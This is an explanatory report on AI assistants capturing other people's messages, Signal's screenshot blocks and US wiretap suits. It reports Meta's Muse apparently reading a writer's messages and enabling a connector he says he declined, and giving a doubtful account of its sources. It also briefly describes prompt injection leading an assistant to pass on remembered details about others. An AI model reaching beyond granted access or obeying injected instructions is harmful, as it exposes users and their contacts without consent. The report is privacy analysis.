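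| Retention | Screenshots for six hours, memory files until the user deletes them | Events for up to 48 hours, memory files until the user deletes them | Messages content in a ChatGPT conversation lasts as long as the conversation |
| Encryption | None for memory files | None for memory files | The plugin reads messages that the Mac has already decrypted |
| Training | Not on screenshots, but possibly on memories used in later sessions | Not on events processed into memories, but possibly on chats that use them | Presumably depends on the user's chat settings |
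| Ways to leave material out | Pausing | Pausing, or choosing apps and websites. Private browsing is always left out | Not asking about it |
| Where OpenAI offered it | Pro subscribers outside the EU, UK and Switzerland | Pro, Business and Enterprise, with Europe excluded at first | All plans, on Macs with Apple's own chips |

### From screenshots to a log of events

The change from Chronicle to Computer History only partly helped third parties. The assistant no longer receives photographs and faces, but it still receives the text of emails such as the one from Ana's sister. Computer History also keeps its raw data longer than Chronicle did. OpenAI deleted Chronicle's screenshots after six hours, though its promise to do so applied only while Chronicle was running.

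Computer History tracks the user closely. The forensic test recorded about 3,500 events in two hours, or roughly one every two seconds. Kaspersky took the figure from a social media post by an investigator known as r3nzsec. His website, IRFlow Timeline, lists him as technical director of incident response at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks. However, an event can be as minor as a click, and the figure does not show how many of other people's messages the software copied.

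The summaries matter more because they last. The software writes one every ten minutes, and the one the MacStories reviewer examined was almost 700 words long. At that rate, an eight-hour day would produce more than 30,000 words, though quiet periods would presumably produce fewer.

Vaughan (2026), in *Computer History*, describes these summaries as deliberately coarse, recording what the user worked on but not the exact content. Other tests suggest that they record more detail. MindStudio, which sells AI agent software, reports in its guide *ChatGPT Computer History* that ChatGPT could refer to particular to-do items the tester had typed in a document. Even a log of Ana's own typing could expose her sister, because a reply such as "I'm so sorry about the scan" reveals the news Ana was responding to.

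OpenAI protects the temporary raw events better than the permanent memory files. Only the ChatGPT app and other apps the user has approved can open the events, but any program running under Ana's account can open the memory files, and so can anyone at her unlocked laptop. Recall at least encrypts its snapshots and deletes the oldest ones when space runs out.

Vaughan gives one-line commands that search the memory files for a project's name or delete entries more than a week old. Ana could use the search command to find entries about her sister and then remove them, provided the summaries name her sister. A thief who had copied the files could find the same entries just as quickly.

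OpenAI also warns of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions on a website or in an app lead an AI model to do something the user did not ask for. A successful attack might make the assistant pass on what it remembers about other people. In August, *OpenAI's ChatGPT Computer History Feature Raises Privacy and Security Concerns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, classed the feature as a hazard, with no reported harm.

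Third parties' information can also end up in training data. OpenAI does not train on the events it processes into memories. However, IT Brief Australia reports that a later chat may include both memories and events, and that OpenAI may train on that chat if the user's settings allow it. If Ana asks for help planning her Friday, the chat could include her sister's diagnosis.

At launch, Computer History was unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Business users there were the first to get it, on 20 August. These customers are the least able to rely on the household exemption, so a European employer that turns the feature on will usually need a legal basis for capturing information about its clients.

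### What OpenAI tells users about consent

On its Chronicle page, OpenAI told users, "Don't use Chronicle to record meetings or communications with others without their consent." The company made the wording stricter for Computer History, telling users to turn the feature off while communicating with others unless they have "prior express consent". If they leave it on, as Notebookcheck explains, chats, emails and video calls end up in the summaries.

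The alert that MacStories saw during setup was narrower, with the user agreeing to pause Computer History during audio and video calls. Someone who read only the alert could reasonably think they didn't need to pause it during text chats.

OpenAI had given a similar instruction in July 2025, when it introduced a record mode that transcribes meetings for ChatGPT Plus subscribers. It told them to "always get the right consents before recording others". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI confirms Mac users are getting a ChatGPT upgrade* contrasts record mode with assistants such as Google's Gemini, which join a meeting as a visible participant. ChatGPT listened through the user's Mac, so the other people in the meeting depended on the user to tell them they were being recorded.

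### Asking six friends

"Prior" means Ana has to ask before the software captures the chat, and "express" means she cannot treat silence as agreement. For her friends to understand what they were agreeing to, she would need to explain that OpenAI's servers process the activity, that the summaries stay on her laptop in unencrypted files, and that the software may send those summaries back to OpenAI when she asks a later question.

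She then needs a clear yes from all six friends, so three thumbs-up and three unanswered messages are not enough. If each friend were 90% likely to agree and they decided independently, there would be a 53% chance that all six would agree. At 80% each, the chance would fall to 26%. Friends influence each other, so the real odds could be better or worse, but unanimous agreement would usually be harder to get in a larger chat.

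Ana would have to ask again whenever someone joined. Opening the chat can also bring up old messages from someone who has since left. If a friend later changed his mind, she would have to stop capturing the chat and might also feel obliged to search the memory files for his name. Her friends can agree only for themselves. If one of them describes a brother's divorce, OpenAI's instruction does not require Ana to ask the brother.

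If anyone refuses, Ana can pause the software each time she opens the chat or exclude the messaging app. Exclusion is more reliable because she only has to remember to do it once. But the settings work by app and website, so excluding one chat would also exclude every other conversation in the same app. Ana would lose part of what she wanted the assistant to remember, which seems a reasonable tradeoff for respecting a friend's refusal.

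Email is harder because, although Ana could ask her sister about future emails in general, she cannot get prior consent from a stranger who writes to her for the first time. To comply, she would have to exclude her email entirely or pause capture before looking at her inbox.

The consent instruction probably does not cover the spreadsheet of 40 clients, because Ana is not communicating with them when she opens it. OpenAI separately suggests that users consider pausing the feature or excluding apps that contain sensitive health, financial or personal information. That advice would cover many client records, but it does not include asking the clients for consent.

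### Whether the instruction protects anyone

Some users will read the instruction and exclude their messaging apps, which protects their friends. A friend who finds out about the software can also cite OpenAI's wording when she objects. But the friends have no agreement with OpenAI, and most will never read a help page for a feature they do not use.

The setup process that Kaspersky describes also doesn't check whether anyone else has agreed. Ana reads the warnings, chooses apps and websites, and approves a series of macOS permission prompts, and she could do all of this honestly without asking anyone else.

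The MacStories reviewer was fairly careful, and before he started he excluded three password managers, which protected his own secrets. He did not exclude Messages, and a colleague's name appeared in a summary. The review does not say whether the colleague had agreed.

The default settings make this more likely. According to MindStudio's guide, Computer History tracks every app unless the user excludes specific apps or switches to a list of permitted ones. OpenAI could instead exclude messaging and email apps until the user adds them, as it already excludes private browsing windows. Webmail might be harder to recognise, though a list of the main webmail sites would cover much of it.

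For now, the instruction probably protects OpenAI more than it protects Ana's friends, because the company can say that she broke its rules. European regulators may not accept that argument, given the EDPB's position on smart glasses. OpenAI could reply that it is only Ana's processor, at least for her memories.

### A plugin for years of messages

The Messages plugin can search years of conversations in iMessage, SMS and RCS, the modern successor to SMS. iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026) reports that it works in Codex and ChatGPT Work but not in regular ChatGPT chats. The plugin can also draft and send messages. By default, the user has to approve each message and its recipients, so Ana has a chance to notice if a text to her manager includes her sister's diagnosis. The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* reports that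 users can turn this approval off.

Ana would have to install the plugin and grant several permissions, including Full Disk Access. Engadget's *ChatGPT on Mac can now read and respond to Apple iMessages* says nobody would install it by accident. Her friends would not have to approve anything.

According to *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026), OpenAI told Fortune that ChatGPT reads messages only when a request specifically needs them, and that it neither indexes the message history nor uploads it automatically. OpenAI also said the ChatGPT conversation stays on the Mac unless the user chooses cloud storage. These are OpenAI's rules for its own software, and the macOS permissions allow much more. Full Disk Access covers more than messages, so Ana has to trust OpenAI to follow its rules.

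The meaning of "local" is less clear here. Holland & Hart's *Is AI Reading Your Attorney-Client Text Message?*, a law firm's note, reports that OpenAI says the plugin processes and stores message content locally by default. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which campaigns for journalists' rights, replies that OpenAI is processing the conversation whenever someone uses ChatGPT. Both could be right if the plugin finds and stores messages on the Mac but sends the relevant ones to a model on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI would then process the words of Ana's sister even if it kept no copy.

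### Is it spyware?

Paul Walsh, a security and privacy expert, told Fortune that the plugin was "one of the most dangerous things I have seen in technology". He compared it to spyware because the people who write to a user never learn that another company's software can read their messages. He accepted that the encryption was intact but argued that this access defeats its purpose.

Walsh is most worried about copies on OpenAI's servers, which he calls a possible "side door" around encryption. Authorities that cannot get a conversation from Apple might ask OpenAI for it. Proton, a privacy company with a commercial interest in such worries, adds that OpenAI can take up to 30 days to fully remove deleted chats, and that some American orders would forbid OpenAI to reveal that it had received them. Sataua rightly points out that the plugin's defaults limit this risk, since OpenAI can hand over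 a copy only if it has stored one.

Dave Richardson, chief technology officer of the mobile security company Lookout, told Fortune that the word "spyware" was "a little too strong". Spyware typically takes information without the user's permission, whereas this feature is off until the user grants access. But he said that the plugin brought "significant risk" to a channel people had considered secure, and that giving companies such as OpenAI access sacrificed many of the benefits of end-to-end encryption.

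Richardson and Walsh disagree mainly about whose permission counts. Richardson is thinking of the Mac's owner, and Walsh of the people who write to her. The plugin is opt-in for Ana but not for her sister, so Richardson's reply does not answer Walsh's complaint. "Spyware" is still a misleading word for the plugin, because spyware usually works against a device's owner, while Ana is entitled to read her messages and has some claim to use software to help her.

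Walsh also distinguishes the plugin from a screenshot of a private text, which he says breaks a friend's trust but does not let another company into the conversation. This is not always true, because people can paste a screenshot into ChatGPT. The Freedom of the Press Foundation makes a similar point when it calls the plugin more "a human trust problem" than a technological one. The foundation's argument is convincing for a single message but weaker for a whole archive, because hardly anyone would take screenshots of ten years of conversations.

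### Whether reading on request is enough

The plugin reads messages only on request, which answers several objections to continuous capture. It does not keep a background log of everyone who writes to Ana. If she asks when Thursday's dinner is, the software may need to read only one thread, and it does not have to keep a separate archive of the others. It should also be unable to read messages she has already deleted, unless they remain in an earlier ChatGPT conversation.

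How much this helps depends on the request. The Next Web reports that the plugin can analyse the archive and summarise whom the user talks to and what they discuss. One such request could reach years of messages from hundreds of people, whereas Computer History starts recording only when the user turns it on. Repeated smaller requests could also expose a great deal over time. In OpenAI's example, according to Engadget, someone asks about conversations missed the day before. If Ana did this every morning, the assistant would read many of her friends' messages by the next day.

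Ana also knows less about what she is sharing through the plugin than when she attaches a window to a chat, because she can look at the window first. If she asks the plugin which hospital her sister mentioned, she cannot know in advance which other messages about hospitals it will read. The answer can remain after the request is finished, and if she keeps the ChatGPT conversation in the cloud, its contents may also inform memories stored there.

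Most importantly, Ana's friends still do not know that an AI agent can read their messages. PhoneArena notes that the other people in a conversation never agreed to let one read or summarise what they wrote. Reading on request gives Ana more control over when this happens, but it does not give her friends any.

The plugin could weaken a precaution Ana has taken for other people. Suppose she excludes Messages from Computer History because a friend objects, then asks the plugin to summarise their group chat. The summary appears in the ChatGPT app, and in the MacStories test, Computer History recorded activity in that app. Unless Ana also excludes ChatGPT, what her friend wrote could still end up in the memory files.

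## Signal's block on phone assistants that read the screen

A user can exclude a messaging app from an assistant's view, but the app's maker can also block screen capture to protect everyone in a conversation. In May 2025, Signal, an encrypted messaging app run by a nonprofit foundation, stopped Microsoft Recall from taking screenshots of its chats on Windows 11. In November 2026, it took similar steps against the assistants that Apple and Google build into phones.

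A messaging app's provider has more reason than an assistant's provider to protect the privacy of third parties, because they are its users too. If Ana's sister writes to Ana on Signal, she has installed Signal herself, probably because it promises privacy, but she may have no account with the company whose assistant reads Ana's screen.

### Why encryption stops at the display

Before Ana sees her sister's message, Signal decrypts it and passes it to the operating system. The operating system draws every window, so it can copy any of them. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, writes in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* (2026) that captured messages go to whatever local database or remote server the assistant uses. Signal can't protect them there, however good its encryption is.

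Signal can still set a screenshot block, but it depends on Microsoft, Apple and Google to enforce the block against their own assistants, because they also make the operating systems.

### The Windows block

*By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025) explains that Signal on Windows sets the same flag that streaming apps use to stop people from copying films. According to Microsoft's documentation, flagged content "won't show up in Recall or any other screenshot application". A screenshot of Signal shows an empty window.

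Signal turned the block on by default on Windows 11. Users can switch it off in the privacy settings, but they first have to confirm a warning that Windows may use the screenshots for features that are not private.

The flag is crude because it treats a single screenshot that Ana takes herself the same way as Recall's constant snapshots. Signal used it because Recall gave app makers nothing more precise. Yet Recall already left out private browsing windows by default, and jlund argues that private messages deserve at least as much caution. This is a fair point, since Microsoft had accepted that Recall should exclude some windows without waiting for the user to do it.

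### The phone blocks

Apple released Siri AI, a much more capable version of its assistant, with iOS 27 in September 2026. A feature called onscreen awareness lets it use what the phone is displaying to answer questions and carry out tasks. People may use Siri AI without meaning to. *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* (Klosowski, 2026) explains that Apple merged it with the phone's search, so someone who pulls down on the screen to find a contact now also calls up Siri. Google's equivalent of onscreen awareness, screen context, lets its Gemini assistant read the screen automatically.

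On iOS 27, Signal blocks all screenshots of its chats by default, through a setting called "Block Siri AI". The block also stops screen recordings, according to Levytam's *Signal Blocks iPhone Screenshots by Default* (2026), and covers the thumbnails shown when someone switches between apps, according to *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026). The latter article notes that, as of 29 November, Siri AI did not support Chinese and screen context worked only in English, so the risk to a sender depends partly on the recipient's language.

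On Android, Signal instead watches for an AI assistant trying to read the screen and then turns on its screenshot block, according to *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages* (Pogorelec, 2026). Signal chose this design because many Android phones give an app no reliable way to detect a screenshot attempt once it has disabled screenshots. Android users can therefore take ordinary screenshots until an assistant appears. The block works only if Signal recognises the assistant, and Whittaker promises protection only on versions of Android where it can.

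Pogorelec took a screenshot inside Signal and got an image of the app's logo on a white background. This confirms that the screenshot block works, but it doesn't directly show what Siri or Gemini receives.

Users can switch off the protection on both kinds of phone, and on iPhones they can also pause it for ten minutes. Signal warns that switching it off may expose their contacts' messages as well as their own.

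Signal has no such block on Macs. Pogorelec attributes this to Apple, which does not provide the documented tools Signal would need. If Ana reads the same chats on her phone and her Mac, the block on her phone does not stop an assistant on the Mac from reading them. Whittaker concedes that blocking screenshots does not stop an agent from finding Signal content elsewhere on a device. For example, an agent might find a photograph that Ana had saved from a chat to her files.

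### Meta's Muse

Meta launched Muse, an AI agent for phones and computers, in September 2026. That month, Jason Aten, who writes for the business magazine *Inc.*, was messaging his podcast co-host, Stephen Robles, about the new iPhones. According to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*, Muse sent Aten a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column. It also flagged a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday. Aten said he remembered explicitly refusing to give Muse access to his messages.

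Tsai (2026), in *Meta AI for Mac and Muse*, quotes an exchange from The Verge in which a user asked Muse where it got its information. Muse replied, "I saw the notification previews, not your message history." But an AI model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and Aten later claimed that Muse had uploaded his whole Messages database.

Meta denied that Muse could have done this without permission. Heer (2026) reports in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* that Meta's Andy Stone said Muse needs both Full Disk Access, a Mac permission that opens almost all of a user's files, and a separate Messages connector. Aten replied that he had declined the connector but later found it enabled in Muse's settings.

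Independent tests support Meta's account of Full Disk Access. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) added code to his own Mac app to test whether it could read the Messages database. macOS blocked it, and when he tried to get access through another app that had permission, the system displayed a prompt that Aten would have noticed. Another developer, Jeff Johnson, concluded that if Muse uploaded Aten's Messages database, Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point. But granting that access does not explain why the connector was on if Aten had declined it.

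For Robles and the editor, this dispute hardly matters, because neither of them had agreed to anything.

In November, Reuters described more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees complained about Muse. One employee had received a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, though she did not remember giving Muse access to other apps (Ma, 2026, *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'*). A Meta spokesperson replied that Android users must opt in before any app can read their notifications, and that Mac users must confirm accessibility and screen-recording access twice. However, another employee reported that Muse had access to his Android notifications by default. Meta said that employees test versions of Muse that differ from the public one, which might explain the contradiction.

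A member of Meta's AI team said that Muse had hallucinated, or made up, some of its strange messages, including unprompted reports of bank balances. Reuters therefore worked with Signal staff and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, to test whether Muse could really read Signal. Muse could read it through notifications on an Android phone and through Apple's accessibility and screenshot tools on a Mac. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same requests failed on an iPhone.

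Signal's November measures block neither of the routes that worked. A notification displays the message outside Signal's window, and Signal has no screenshot block on the Mac. Ana could hide the text of messages in her notifications, but her sister would have to rely on her to do it.

The failure on the iPhone is consistent with Apple's rules. Gruber (2026) explains in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* that no iPhone permission lets another company's app read a user's iMessage or WhatsApp conversations. Apple's own assistant is therefore the main concern there, and it is the one Signal has blocked. Gruber adds that the European Union wants to use its competition rules for large platforms to make Apple open up this access. That might give users a better choice of assistants, but it would also remove a protection that the people they message now get without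 asking.

### Who controls the assistant's access

In October 2026, Apple added a setting to iOS 27.2 that lets users exclude individual apps from Siri AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had asked for such a setting at the operating-system level earlier that year, even if users would lose some features. In that request, which Klosowski (2026) repeats in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*, the group also criticised Gemini's controls as hard to understand.

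Signal recommends that macOS 27 users add the app to their list of excluded apps. Pogorelec describes this as protection against "proactive access" by Siri AI. If that means access that Siri starts on its own, the list may not stop Siri from reading a Signal window when Ana asks it to.

The user controls Apple's list, so it helps Ana's sister only if Ana finds the setting and thinks of her. Signal's developers set its block, so her sister's messages are protected unless Ana does something to expose them. Since most people leave most settings alone, this difference probably matters more than any technical one.

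| Control | Who turns it on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signal's block on Windows 11 and iOS 27 | Signal, by default | Notifications and saved files |
| Signal's block on Android | Signal, when it detects an assistant | Notifications, saved files and any assistant it fails to detect |
| Apple's list of excluded apps | The user | Other companies' assistants |
| Apple's new Mac permission prompts | Apple shows them, but the user decides | Siri AI and apps that already have access |

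Apple announced the new prompts on 2 October, a little over a week after Aten's story. Its statement, which Gruber quotes, said that broad access to a Mac "can also compromise the privacy of the people users are communicating with". Few assistant makers acknowledge third parties so directly, but Apple's remedy is still a warning to the user. In a test version of macOS 27.3, users must click three red "OK" buttons to give an app Full Disk Access. The preselected button lets them choose particular folders instead.

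Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, quotes Apple as saying that existing permissions will remain in effect. If one of Ana's friends gave Muse full access in September, he will not see the new warning unless Muse requests a new permission.

Signal wants operating systems to give developers more control. It has two demands:

1. Developers should have an easy, documented way to opt their apps out of AI access, including access through the screen, files, notifications and programming interfaces, without making the apps less useful.
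2. Operating-system companies should publish better documentation of how their AI agents obtain and process data.

Such an opt-out would replace the film flag with something designed for the purpose. It would also cover the notifications that Muse read, if the operating system applied it to other companies' agents as well as its own. Whittaker discusses those agents separately and says that developers need tools against them too.

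The demand for documentation matters because Signal's developers spent months investigating iOS and Android to learn what happens when an assistant reads an app. Without a specification, Signal can only find out that a block has stopped working by retesting it after each update.

Apple and Google could answer that they protect the data even when an assistant uses it. One method is confidential computing, in which a server processes data in an isolated area that its operator is not supposed to be able to read. Whittaker does not consider this a complete solution, because the companies would still decide how much privacy to guarantee. Nobody has asked Ana's sister whether she would accept such a system, though she might if it were well designed.

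Smalley (2026) reports in *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems to protect data* that Microsoft and Google declined to comment on Signal's announcement, and that Apple did not immediately respond. Whittaker is nevertheless "cautiously optimistic", because Apple and Google are discussing the problem with Signal. Signal's strongest threat is to leave a platform, and in 2025 jlund wrote that Signal would have to stop supporting any platform that was no longer a suitable foundation for private messaging. But if Signal left Windows, its users there might move to an app with no block.

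### What the blocks cost users

People have good reasons to screenshot a chat. Ana might want to save an address or show the police a threatening message. The ten-minute pause on iPhones covers most of these cases, although Siri AI could presumably read the chat during that time. The block is a minor inconvenience for most people but a bigger one for anyone who regularly documents conversations, such as someone collecting evidence of harassment.

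Some blind and partially sighted people could lose much more, because screen readers and magnifiers may not work properly with the Windows block, as jlund acknowledges. A user who depends on one of them may have to turn the block off, and Recall can then capture her friends' messages if it is running. She should be able to read her messages and still protect the people who sent them.

Closing the accessibility interface would be far worse, because screen readers cannot work without it. Signal does not ask for this. Whittaker complains that AI agents are using settings meant for disabled people as a "skeleton key" to other apps.

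Apple is trying to separate the two uses. The test version of macOS 27.3 has an Accessibility setting for assistive tools and a separate permission, System & App Protection Override, for other apps that control the Mac. The warnings for the override make users acknowledge that an app can "read and monitor everything" (Heer, 2026, *Apple Previews Restrictions to Full Disk Access Coming in MacOS*). Developers of assistive tools can apply to Apple for an exemption that lets their new users skip the extra steps.

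This is better than closing the interface to everyone, but some software belongs in both groups. An AI assistant that describes a group chat to a blind user is an assistive tool, and it may also send her friends' messages to a company's servers. Permission to read the screen does not control what the software keeps. Apple would also have to decide which products count as assistive, and a small developer with an unusual tool could have trouble getting approval.

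Ana could also object on principle. She owns the phone, and her sister wanted her to read the message, so it is not obvious why Signal should decide what other software on the phone may do with it. Signal's best answer is that the block is only a default, which Ana can turn off, unlike the copying restriction on a protected film.

Signal's proposed opt-out might not leave her that choice, because the demand does not specify whether users could reverse a developer's decision. If they could not, developers could block assistants for reasons unrelated to privacy. Ma reports that Amazon already refuses to let Muse shop on its site. Amazon may have security concerns, but a shop also benefits when customers cannot send an agent to compare prices. An opt-out that users could override, as they can with Signal's own blocks, would avoid most of this problem and still protect third parties by default.

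Restrictions on other companies' agents can also favour the operating system's own agent. Heer doubts that protecting Siri is Apple's motive, but expects Siri to avoid the warnings its competitors have to show. A rule that blocks Muse but allows Siri would protect the sister only partly.

### When one person turns the block off

Signal's setting applies to one device. Ana's group chat has seven members, so a message from one friend appears on six other people's phones, and perhaps their computers. If one of them turns off the block, or reads the chat on a Mac, an assistant on that device may be able to read what everyone writes. Neither of Signal's announcements mentions a way for the others to find out.

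Private messaging had this weakness before AI assistants. Heer gives the example of Apple's iCloud backups, which by default store Messages conversations in a form that Apple can decrypt. A user can turn on stronger encryption, but Apple can still read the same conversation in the backup of a friend who has not.

Signal could reduce the problem by making the block a setting for the whole chat, like the timer for disappearing messages, which already applies to everyone in a conversation. One person could then ask that no assistant read her messages, and the others would at least know that she had asked. On a Mac, though, Signal would still have no reliable way to enforce her request.

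## American wiretap suits over assistants that take in other people's communications

Signal's block protects a message only on devices where the block is on and works. If an assistant reads the message anyway, an American sender may be able to sue under wiretap laws, which legislators wrote with telephones in mind. Plaintiffs are now using these laws against AI products, including some plaintiffs who have never used the product they are suing over.

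### Whose consent counts

The federal Wiretap Act lets people sue anyone who intentionally intercepts their communications, including emails. Intercepting a communication means acquiring its contents with a device. This is normally lawful if one party to the communication agreed to it beforehand, a rule known as one-party consent. Ana is a party to her sister's email, so even if her assistant intercepts it, her agreement would usually defeat a federal claim.

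An exception applies to anyone who intercepts a communication in order to commit a crime or a tort, meaning a civil wrong such as invasion of privacy. For example, a man who secretly tapes a call to blackmail the other person cannot rely on his own consent. The crime or tort must be independent of the interception, as Bleicher and Landis (2026) explain in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*.

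The California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 is stricter because it requires all-party consent. Section 631 prohibits reading a message, or trying to learn its contents, without the consent of all parties. This section applies while the message is "in transit" or "is being sent from, or received at any place within this state". Section 632 prohibits recording or eavesdropping on a confidential communication without the consent of all parties. A communication is confidential if any party can reasonably expect that nobody is overhearing or recording it.

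The California act lets victims claim a fixed minimum sum without proving a loss. A state appeals court wrote in 1993 that any invasion of privacy is "an affront to human dignity", which legislators could value at $3,000 or more. Several other states, including Florida and Pennsylvania, also require everyone's consent.

### People without Gmail accounts

Google used to scan emails sent to and from Gmail accounts, allegedly to choose advertisements and build profiles of users. The first of seven related lawsuits began in 2010. Some of the plaintiffs had no Gmail account and had only exchanged emails with people who did, which put them in much the same position as Ana's sister.

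Google asked the US District Court for the Northern District of California to dismiss the suits. Judge Lucy Koh allowed most of the claims to continue in *In re Google Inc. Gmail Litigation* (2013). At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could amount to a violation.

Google first relied on an exemption for communications providers acting in the ordinary course of their business. Koh read it narrowly, as covering only interceptions that help to deliver a message or are incidental to delivering it, but Gmail could deliver emails without profiling anyone. She accepted that some other features, such as spam control, might qualify.

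Google also argued that everybody had consented. It said that Gmail users had accepted its terms and that other people knew software processes email. Koh found that the terms did not tell users about the scanning at issue. For people without accounts, the precedents Google cited showed only that a sender accepts that the recipient may keep or forward an email, not that the sender accepts interception by another company. She wrote that Google's theory "would eviscerate the rule against interception".

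Koh held that section 631 applies to email but dismissed the claims under section 632. She reasoned that an email is not confidential under that section because the recipient's computer keeps a copy that the recipient can easily pass on. She saw no contradiction between the two rulings, since the sister can expect Ana to have a copy of her email without having agreed that Google may read it.

The plaintiffs then asked to represent everyone in their position. Koh refused in March 2014 because people might have known different things about the scanning, so the court would have to decide separately whether each person had consented. The remaining plaintiffs ended their cases that year.

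In September 2015 Daniel Matera, who had never had a Gmail account, sued Google on behalf of others like him. His proposed California class had no end date, but his federal class covered only emails from before 19 December 2014, according to the same court's *Matera v. Google Inc* (2016). Google's privacy policy of that date told users that its systems analysed their emails for purposes including tailored advertising. The federal claims presumably stopped there because Gmail users had now consented, and one party's consent is enough under federal law. If so, Google's disclosure to Gmail users also ended non-users' federal claims over later emails.

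Koh let Matera's main claims proceed in 2016, and Google then offered a settlement. According to *Judge Rejects Google Deal Over Email Scanning* (Roberts, 2017), the settlement would have paid $2.2 million to the lawyers and nothing to the people whose emails Google had scanned. Koh rejected it in March 2017, partly because the notice to those people did not clearly explain what Google had done. eWeek reports that she also doubted whether scanning emails in transit for a "dual purpose" would comply with the law.

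The judge approved a revised settlement of the Gmail privacy case in February 2018. It prohibits Google from processing emails for advertising before it delivers them, according to MLex's *Judge grants final approval to second settlement in Gmail privacy case* (2018). The litigation therefore ended without a final decision on whether the scanning was illegal. A screen-reading assistant would not break a rule like the one in the settlement, because it reads emails only after delivery.

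### Otter.ai

Otter.ai makes software that transcribes online meetings. Justin Brewer, a Californian, sued the company in August 2025, and the court later combined his case with others. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls*, the plaintiffs had no Otter accounts but attended meetings with people who used the software. They allege that Otter recorded them without their consent and used the recordings to train its AI.

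ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Otter's policy leaves customers to get consent from the other people in a meeting. OpenAI gives users of Computer History a similar instruction. Otter argued in court that it merely provides a service for the meeting's host and is not an outsider listening in.

In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee refused to dismiss the main claims against Otter. She found that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept and used conversations for its own commercial purposes, such as developing AI models. They can now argue that Otter was an eavesdropper under California law, as Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains. Claims under the federal Wiretap Act and an Illinois law on biometric data, such as voiceprints, also survived.

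Judge Lee dismissed the claims that Otter had gained unauthorised access to computers, though the plaintiffs may amend them. She also found that several plaintiffs had not adequately alleged a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). Nobody has yet proved what Otter did with the recordings.

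### Granola's invisible notetaker

Otter's software can join a meeting as a visible participant, so other people have a chance to notice it. Granola's software works more like a screen-reading assistant. It captures sound from the user's microphone and speakers, and nothing appears in the list of participants. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) reports that the complaint quotes Granola's website as advertising that "Other people in the room won't know it's there."

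Tarra Chamberlain, who lives in Florida, sued Granola on 30 July 2026. She says she never used the product or agreed to its terms, and that another person's copy recorded her in a meeting. She wants to represent a nationwide class and a smaller California class. In her complaint, she concedes that Granola can post a notice in the meeting's chat or add a watermark to the user's video, but says users have to turn these features on.

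Chamberlain also alleges that, on some subscription plans, Granola trains its AI on anonymised meeting data unless the customer opts out. The other people in the meeting cannot opt out because they have no accounts. Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) adds that, according to Granola, data cannot be removed from a model once training is complete. All of this remains allegation, and Bleicher and Landis, writing in late October, report no ruling in the case.

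The Granola user's consent is the main obstacle to Chamberlain's federal claim. She replies that Granola's violations of California's privacy act and other laws bring the case within the exception for crimes and torts. Her reliance on the privacy act looks weak, because the recording itself is the violation and is hardly a separate wrong. Morrison Foerster's *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers* describes the Otter plaintiffs' theory that later training AI on the conversations intruded on their privacy and wrongfully took their property. That theory fits the exception better, though a company can answer that it wanted to improve a product, not to commit a tort.

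### Gemini in Gmail

Thomas Thele filed *Thele v. Google* in November 2025, alleging that Google had switched on its Gemini assistant by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the complaint says this gave Gemini access to "literally every email and attachment sent and received" in users' accounts. The proposed class, quoted in National Law Review, is limited to people with Google accounts, so it would exclude someone like Matera, even though his emails could be in the same inboxes.

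On 7 July 2026 Judge Noel Wise dismissed the complaint because the plaintiffs lacked standing, which in federal court requires a concrete injury. Wen explains on a class-action blog that the complaint listed medical, financial and other information that Gemini "could have" accessed, but did not identify anything Gemini had accessed or used. Wise also held that the plaintiffs could not seek an order against Google, because they could remove any future risk by switching the feature off.

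The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint, according to Bleicher and Landis. The July ruling did not decide whether Google needed anyone's consent.

Ana's sister could answer the argument about switching the feature off, since she has no access to the settings on Ana's laptop. She would find it much harder to meet the requirement to say what the assistant actually read.

### Whether text on a screen is still in transit

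Wiretap law protects communications in transit. Koh stressed in the Gmail case that the Wiretap Act treats these differently from messages already in the recipient's possession. By the time Ana's screen displays an email, it has already reached her mailbox, perhaps hours earlier. That delay is probably the biggest obstacle to a wiretap claim over screen capture.

Section 631 also covers a message while someone is receiving it. The sister could argue that an email captured seconds after it arrives is still being received. That argument would be more convincing for a live chat than for an inbox that Ana opens the next morning. Section 632 does not require the message to be in transit, but Koh's view that emails are not confidential would probably exclude most written messages. California appeals courts had already reached the same conclusion about online chats.

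| What the assistant captures | In transit or being received (section 631)? | Confidential (section 632)? |
|---|---|---|
| An email that Ana opens the next morning | Probably not | No, on Koh's reasoning |
| A chat message as it arrives | Arguable | Probably not, because the recipient can keep and share it |
| A chat message set to disappear | Arguable if captured on arrival | Arguable, because the sender did not expect a lasting copy |
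| Live captions of a private video call | Probably | Probably, if nobody has said that software is recording |
| A spreadsheet of clients | No | No, because Ana is not communicating with them |

Live captions are the strongest case because they turn speech into text during the call, much as Otter and Granola do. Section 632 can also apply to a participant who secretly records a conversation, so Ana herself might be liable for capturing a call with her sister.

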